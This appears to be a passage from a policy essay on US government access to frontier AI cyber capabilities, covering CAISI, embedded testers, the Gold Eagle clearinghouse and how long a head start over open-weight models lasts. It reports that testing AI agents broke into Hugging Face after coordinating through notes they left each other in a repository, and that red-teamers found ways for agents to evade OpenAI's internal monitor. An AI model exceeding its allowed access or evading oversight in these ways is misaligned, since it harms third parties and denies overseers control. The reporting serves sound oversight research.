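In early June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Those reports could have given outsiders some view of the results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, added that CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally.

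Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a June 26 letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked officials to make CAISI's research public where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's earlier reports had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

CAISI did start publishing again. The list of its work on the website of NIST, its parent agency, includes three model evaluations since the June instruction:

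- GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16.
- Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which CAISI tested with Britain's AI Security Institute in July.
- GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14.

CAISI has also issued advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. None of the three evaluations is of an American model. The latest evaluation of an American model on NIST's list seems to be from the joint tests with Britain in late 2024, so there was no regular series of reports on American models for the June instruction to end. But the instruction came just when such reports would have been most useful. For example, CAISI tested GPT-5.6 before its public launch, and a published summary could have shown why the launch had to wait.

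Publishing reports only on Chinese models is partly defensible. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so a report on it reveals little and warns people who might install it. But reports on the weaknesses of one country's models don't show buyers whether the other country's models are better.

Even the reports on Chinese models may now cover less. On August 13 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Citing press reports, Khanna said that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's AI plan had called for it to study both. He also complained about turnover among CAISI's directors. One lost the job after four days in April, and the next resigned in July after three months. Khanna asked for an explanation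 by September 1.

CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though its website still uses the old name in places. The change followed an order Trump signed at the end of September renaming AI "Super Intelligence" (Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). During a nationwide halt to flights in November, the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter who said "AI" (Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). CAISSI's duties still include unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities and assessments of both American and foreign systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Nothing in that description prevents it from publishing on an American model.

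### Outside testers inside the companies

Two companies gave outsiders more access during the period when the government was publishing less. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside testers get less access and less freedom to publish.

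OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR had already shown what testers can achieve with this kind of access. One of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company, and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that, when they started, OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR published the results in October as *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, and OpenAI now monitors all such training for its most capable models.

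These testers have some of the advantages that Matt Blaze had with the Clipper chip, including the right to publish unwelcome results. But they have access because the companies invited them. OpenAI negotiates what its assessors examine, and neither company has given them power over a release. Unlike the NSA, they also can't test a model against classified networks.

Private testing may still affect how much control the government takes. Leicht argues that once important information is classified, intelligence agencies can keep claiming that only they know enough to make decisions. Outside testers who are visibly better at evaluating models would weaken that claim. But the testers would have to grow quickly, and officials would have to care who is most competent, which the June disputes give some reason to doubt.

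### Gold Eagle

Section 2(d) of the order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for getting flaws repaired. The Treasury was to consult the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA, and to work "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry" and operators of critical infrastructure. The law firm Paul Hastings quotes the clause in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*. The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on July 14, twelve days after the deadline.

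Gold Eagle is meant to stop organisations from scanning the same software twice, check that reported flaws are real, and coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. It is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and CISA. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* noted that open-source software providers also take part.

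Checking and patching have lagged far behind the rate at which Anthropic's models find flaws. A government body could help by paying for the checking or by telling volunteer maintainers which reports are urgent.

It is less clear how much of this Gold Eagle has done. At the launch, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had begun taking in flaws, ranking them and coordinating checks, but didn't say how many flaws it had received or how many had patches. Anthropic publishes both numbers for the flaws it reports, despite the problems with its records.

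The announcement also did not explain how companies would join or what rules would cover the information they shared (Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026)). Protect Democracy asked for the terms the government gives participating companies, but Bot Mutiny found no such record on the government's list.

The terms matter because a company that reports an unpatched flaw to Gold Eagle is giving it to a system that the Pentagon helps run. China's rule requires companies to report flaws, which then go to organisations linked to hacking. Gold Eagle is voluntary, and a September guide for companies, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), describes it as one of several options. But the White House announcement doesn't promise that agencies won't exploit a flaw before its maker can fix it. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine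 Speed’ to Cyber Defense* says Gold Eagle's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find, so making that promise publicly would probably help.

### Whether agencies must report what they find

No published rule requires an agency to tell Gold Eagle about the flaws it finds through early access to a model. The order's section on early access covers how the government must protect the developer's model but not what it must do with the results. An NSA team that finds a flaw in Windows would therefore normally follow the equities process, in which a board of agencies can decide to keep the flaw secret.

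The board might not get to decide. The equities rules exempt flaws that an agency bought under a non-disclosure agreement. Section 3 attaches "nondisclosure requirements" to the government's access to a model (Federal Register), so an agency might claim that a flaw it found with the model is exempt too.

The better reading is probably that it couldn't. The exemption is for agencies that buy a flaw from a seller who wants to control the information. Here the agency finds the flaw itself, usually in a third company's software, and the developer wants to protect its model. Microsoft could learn that Windows has a flaw without learning anything about how the model works.

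But an agreement could be broad enough to make everything the model produces confidential, including its reports on flaws. An agency could then argue that it needs the developer's permission to disclose them. It could also argue that disclosing the type of flaw would reveal what an unreleased model can do. Whether such terms would trigger the exemption is an open legal question, and the documents the government is withholding include the framework that is supposed to set out the nondisclosure terms. Officials could settle the matter with one sentence saying that flaws in other companies' software are not confidential under the agreement.

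### Ways to stay under a secret threshold

A secret threshold makes it harder for a developer to aim just below it, but it can also give the developer a reason not to learn how capable its model is. The developer decides, based on its own tests, whether to ask the government if a model is covered. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a serious flaw each time it searches a program. A developer that runs one search will probably see nothing, while one that runs 300 has about a 95% chance of seeing the model succeed at least once. The first developer can truthfully say it had no reason to think the model was covered. Anthropic ran its search on OpenBSD a thousand times before announcing Mythos Preview, but a company that expected the results to delay its launch might run fewer searches.

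Developers could also improve a model after the government has reviewed it and call the new version an update. De Mooy warns that fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, can add dangerous abilities at little cost. If the government reviewed only the launch-ready version, it would miss such changes unless developers had to report them. But a modest version number doesn't guarantee an exemption, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.6.

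A third option is to keep a model inside the company for longer. Under the framework, developers are asked to submit models shortly before launch, so they can use a stronger model for their own research for months without submitting it. If Nolan is right that staff lose some access during the review, developers have another reason to delay submission.

Models can cause harm before they are released. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the break-in to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository. The agents later used the notes to share partial exploits and divide up the work. A review in the last 30 days before launch could come too late to prevent a similar break-in.

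The framework covers only closed models, so developers can avoid it by publishing a model's parameters. That would be a strange result, because nobody can withdraw a model once its parameters are public. Few leading companies are likely to publish them just to avoid a month's wait, because they make their money by selling access.

There is no public evidence that any developer has done any of these things to avoid review. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders don't know the threshold or which models the government has reviewed, so they couldn't recognise a model that should have been reviewed but wasn't. De Mooy proposes annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, for how long and with what result. These would make avoidance somewhat easier to spot without revealing the tests.

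### The RSA records of September 2026

In September, two people at AI companies handled a different security capability openly. Breaking RSA encryption means factoring the public key, and researchers measure progress by trying to factor published challenge numbers that don't protect anyone's data. The largest one factored by 2020 had 829 bits, and that record stood for six years.

On September 3 Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of Devin, the company's AI coding agent. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number. PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the agents had adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, and that the work used otherwise idle machines. Weis warned that many organisations with large numbers of these processors could now break 1024-bit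 keys.

The warning is plausible. Factoring a 1024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much computing as factoring an 896-bit one, by the usual formula for the best known method. That is a lot for one person with spare machines but not for a large data centre. Anyone who still relies on 1024-bit keys can read about the danger and switch to longer ones.

Openness was easier here than with a zero-day because the remedy already existed and the announcement didn't expose a mistake in any particular product. The announcement may still have encouraged some attackers to try the same thing. But the same people could have kept quiet. An intelligence agency that made this advance first would have had a strong reason to keep it secret, because it could then read traffic that its targets believed was safe. When the Logjam researchers suspected in 2015 that the NSA could break a different kind of 1024-bit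 encryption, they had to rely on leaked documents and a rough cost estimate.

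## How rivals and allies responded, and how long a head start lasts

An agency with a new AI model has an advantage only until its adversaries have something as good. Some may get access to the model early, like the chat group that used Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic announced it. But the head start ends entirely once an equally capable open-weight model comes out, because criminals can then use that model and no company can stop them. The lag between the best closed and open-weight models is therefore a reasonable first estimate of how long a head start lasts.

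### Measuring the lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put open-weight models' lag behind closed models at about three months as of December 3. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between it and the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale.

The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on November 4. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The 64-day figure is more useful for estimating a head start. For earlier releases, the gap ranged from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

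The lag in hacking ability looked longer. In October, Barry compared models on an index that Epoch AI builds from cybersecurity tests (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on this index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

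Barry also counted back from October, but Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. GLM-5.3 overtook GPT-5.4 after five to six months and was close to GPT-5.5 after about four.

Open-weight models are not always further behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched a model from six months before in general ability, but one from four months before in cyber ability.

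*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a similar range for cyber. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a long simulated attack. For models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. It warned that the narrower gap didn't show whether open-weight developers could repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

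All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. A Chinese agency could presumably use a Chinese model before its public release, so a head start over a rival state may be shorter than one over criminals.

### From Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said it was too late to keep strong hacking tools from malicious users. Uren (2026) agreed in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

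A joint British and American test of Kimi K3 the next month suggested this was premature. By Raschka's measure, the model was only 95 days behind the best closed models in general ability. UK AISI and CAISI published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four days before the model's parameters were due out.

In one test, each model tried to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, into working exploits. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code. The strongest American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Another test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. But it finished once in ten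 attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The testers concluded that it could attack a small, poorly defended business network on its own if someone first gave it access to the network.

The remaining gap narrowed quickly. GLM-5.3 followed in August. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the head start from Project Glasswing was over, because similarly capable models "have now arrived". In simulated tests at the company, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

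GLM-5.3, from Anthropic's competitor Z.ai, still scored slightly below Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the Epoch index, at 160 against 165. But both models can build a complete exploit without help, the ability that had worried Anthropic most. The best-documented head start so far therefore lasted a little under five months, from early April to late August.

### How much time is left for a hospital

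In a hypothetical timeline, US agencies get a new model on day 0, trusted partners get it on day 30, and the public gets it on day 43. The 13-day gap between partners and the public matches the releases of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A software maker takes 14 days to write a patch, the average Anthropic gave for serious flaws. A hospital then takes another 60 days to install it, though that figure is only a guess. An equally capable open-weight model comes out on day 90 or day 180.

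| Who finds the flaw first | Patch ready | Hospital protected | If the lag is 90 days | If the lag is 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agency on day 0, which reports it immediately | Day 14 | Day 74 | 16 days to spare | 106 days to spare |
| A partner on day 30, after the agency kept it secret or missed it | Day 44 | Day 104 | 14 days late | 76 days to spare |
| A hospital, small firm or ally outside the partner group on day 43 | Day 57 | Day 117 | 27 days late | 63 days to spare |

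With a six-month lag, the order of access matters much less, because even those who get the model last have about two months to spare. With a three-month lag, the hospital is protected in time only if the agency reports what it finds. Giving everyone the model on day 0 could also have protected the hospital by day 74, but attackers would have had six more weeks to look for jailbreaks. The government's 30 days therefore help the hospital if the agency passes flaws on, but are mostly a disadvantage if it doesn't.

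The 14-day patch is an optimistic assumption. If volunteers took the full 90 days that Anthropic has normally allowed before publishing a flaw, a three-month lag would be over before the hospital could install anything.

The example also assumes that attackers can't exploit the flaw until they have an equally good model. Once a fix is public, a weaker model may be enough, because the fix shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 and Firefox in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Mozilla publishes corrected code before users receive the corrected browser. The model used that code to identify the flaw and built a web page that could copy a file from a visitor's computer.

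This worked against all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack took less than 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing, although the whole project cost more than $100,000. For the most recent versions, the fix alone wasn't enough, and the attack also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired. The researchers spent a similar amount attacking Chrome and failed.

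For open-source software like Firefox, then, a hospital that is slow to update might be safe for only a couple of days after the fix appears, regardless of who got the model first. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update late. This secrecy helps less than it used to, because GLM-5.3 worked from the corrected code rather than the reports.

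Commercial software whose code is private may resist attack for longer. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work backwards from Windows patches to the flaws they fix, but Ament and colleagues haven't tried this with open-weight models. For now, a head start mainly protects users while defenders find flaws and write patches. It gives much less protection to people who are slow to install those patches.

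### Rediscovery by similar models

In the 2017 studies, people who used automated tools found the same flaws as one another more often than specialists who read obscure code by hand did. AI should make such overlap more common in obscure code too, because developers train their models on much of the same public code, and anyone can have a model read the tedious parts of a program thousands of times.

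A flaw is also more likely to be found when more groups search for it. If a thousand searches give one group a 63% chance of finding a particular flaw, and three groups each run a thousand, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them finds it. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD was as large as one group's in this example, and plenty of companies, criminal groups and governments could afford to do the same.

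There is also a selection effect, because the flaws an agency finds using an AI model are ones that AI models can find. The next comparable model is likely to be able to find them too, whereas the agency's other secrets might include flaws that only a very unusual person would notice.

The evidence from 2026 is indirect. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws Anthropic's models found before the company reported them. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. That shows a second company searching on a large scale, but it doesn't show how many of those flaws Anthropic's models had also found.

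Comparing the two companies' lists would directly measure how many of one model's discoveries another model repeats. If one model found 100 flaws in a program, another found 50, and 25 were on both lists, the second model would have rediscovered a quarter of the flaws the first one found. If the searches were independent, the second model would probably have found about a quarter of all the program's flaws too, which would suggest a total of about 200. But similar models tend to find the same flaws, so the real total would probably be higher.

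RAND's data suggested that about half of secret flaws stay secret for five years, which is tolerable for an agency that finds them useful for espionage. But a flaw that an AI model found is probably fairly safe to keep secret only while few people have a comparable model, and it becomes much riskier within months as others catch up. An agency that reviews its secrets once a year could easily be too late. It would make more sense to review each of these flaws whenever a strong open-weight model comes out.

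### Allied models and testers

The June cut-off clearly showed allies that they could lose an American model overnight. It is harder to show that the cut-off led to their plans for models of their own.

RUSI describes two European projects from around that time. The European Commission announced a Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes support for European open-source tools and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act to expand computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said it would design the country's "first fully sovereign frontier AI model".

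The Commission had promised the cloud and AI law in April 2025, more than a year before the cut-off. The British group presumably also needed more than a few days to organise. Latin America's shared model, Latam-GPT, dates from February 2026. US policy can't have started these projects, but it has given their supporters a much better argument for funding them. None of them is evidence that an ally will soon have a model as good as the American ones.

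Allied governments also want to test American models, and Britain still had unusual access to them after the executive order. For the Kimi K3 assessment in July, the joint team ran closed American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. This is good evidence that the partnership survived the June disputes, but it doesn't show whether the British institute still gets models before launch or how its access compares with that of the trusted partners.

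The European Union's AI Office has a legal right to evaluate models and can appoint independent experts to do so, but RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. Under the EU's code of practice, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate access", but the code doesn't define the term.

Open-weight models don't raise this problem, because an institute can download them like anyone else. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on October 30. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the institute found the model more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor. If Washington restricts early access to American models, allied testers could end up knowing more about Chinese ones.

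### China's staged releases

Chinese companies have started staging their releases too. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the parameters for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls. Selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro from October 23 and promised the parameters by November 4 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

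These delays look like a shorter version of what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. They probably achieve less, because no one can add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

It isn't clear whether the Chinese state gets first use of any of these models. Since 2023 China has required companies to complete a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public if it could influence opinion. That rule is mainly about content and doesn't give any intelligence agency a period of exclusive use.

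China may have less need for a period of government-first access because it already collects reports of software flaws. If Z.ai reported its 2,436 findings to the software's makers, any that do business in China would have had two days to tell the industry ministry. The state could therefore learn much of what a model had found without using the model, even when a foreign company or researcher ran the search.

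### Slowing rivals or losing customers

Supporters of tighter access argue that rivals catch up partly through distillation, training a model on a stronger one's answers. If so, rivals can't start distilling a closed model until its public release, and delaying the release delays them too. In the example above, an open-weight model that would have come out on day 90 would instead come out on day 133. The hospital that got the model last would then have 16 days to spare instead of being 27 days late.

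Some evidence supports this. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) describes a lull of more than two months in major Chinese releases after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation and three US agencies, including the NSA, intervened. Many people took the lull as proof that Chinese developers had depended on copying.

佘 disagrees, pointing out that Kimi K3.1 Pro then appeared despite the new defences. Moonshot attributes the earlier Kimi K3's progress to its own technical innovations. Chinese developers also have less money and computing power than American ones, which could explain a slow couple of months. GLM-5.3 came out during those months. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, which doesn't require answers from another company's model.

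The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may still explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at exploits than at other tasks. Public versions of American models refuse many hacking requests, so a developer copying them would get few good examples. If so, safeguards on public models slow developers who rely on copying more than a 30-day delay does. The delay can hold those developers back by at most 30 days, and it has no effect on developers who don't rely on copying.

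The opposing argument is that restrictions drive foreign customers to Chinese models. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, that Singapore's national AI programme builds on it, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. Price is part of the appeal. UK AISI calculated that one run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the best Chinese models aren't always cheaper. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

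Defenders also have a reason to want open-weight models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used them to fight off the OpenAI agents that attacked it. A company under attack needs a model that won't refuse to handle attack code and that no one can withdraw.

Chinese models were popular well before June, however, and there is no good count of customers who switched because of the cut-off. Brokat won over European banks in the 1990s with stronger encryption than American browsers offered, but a foreign bank that gets the same AI model as everyone else six weeks late has much less reason to change supplier. The bank has a stronger reason if its systems depend on a model that Washington might switch off without warning, as it did with Fable 5.
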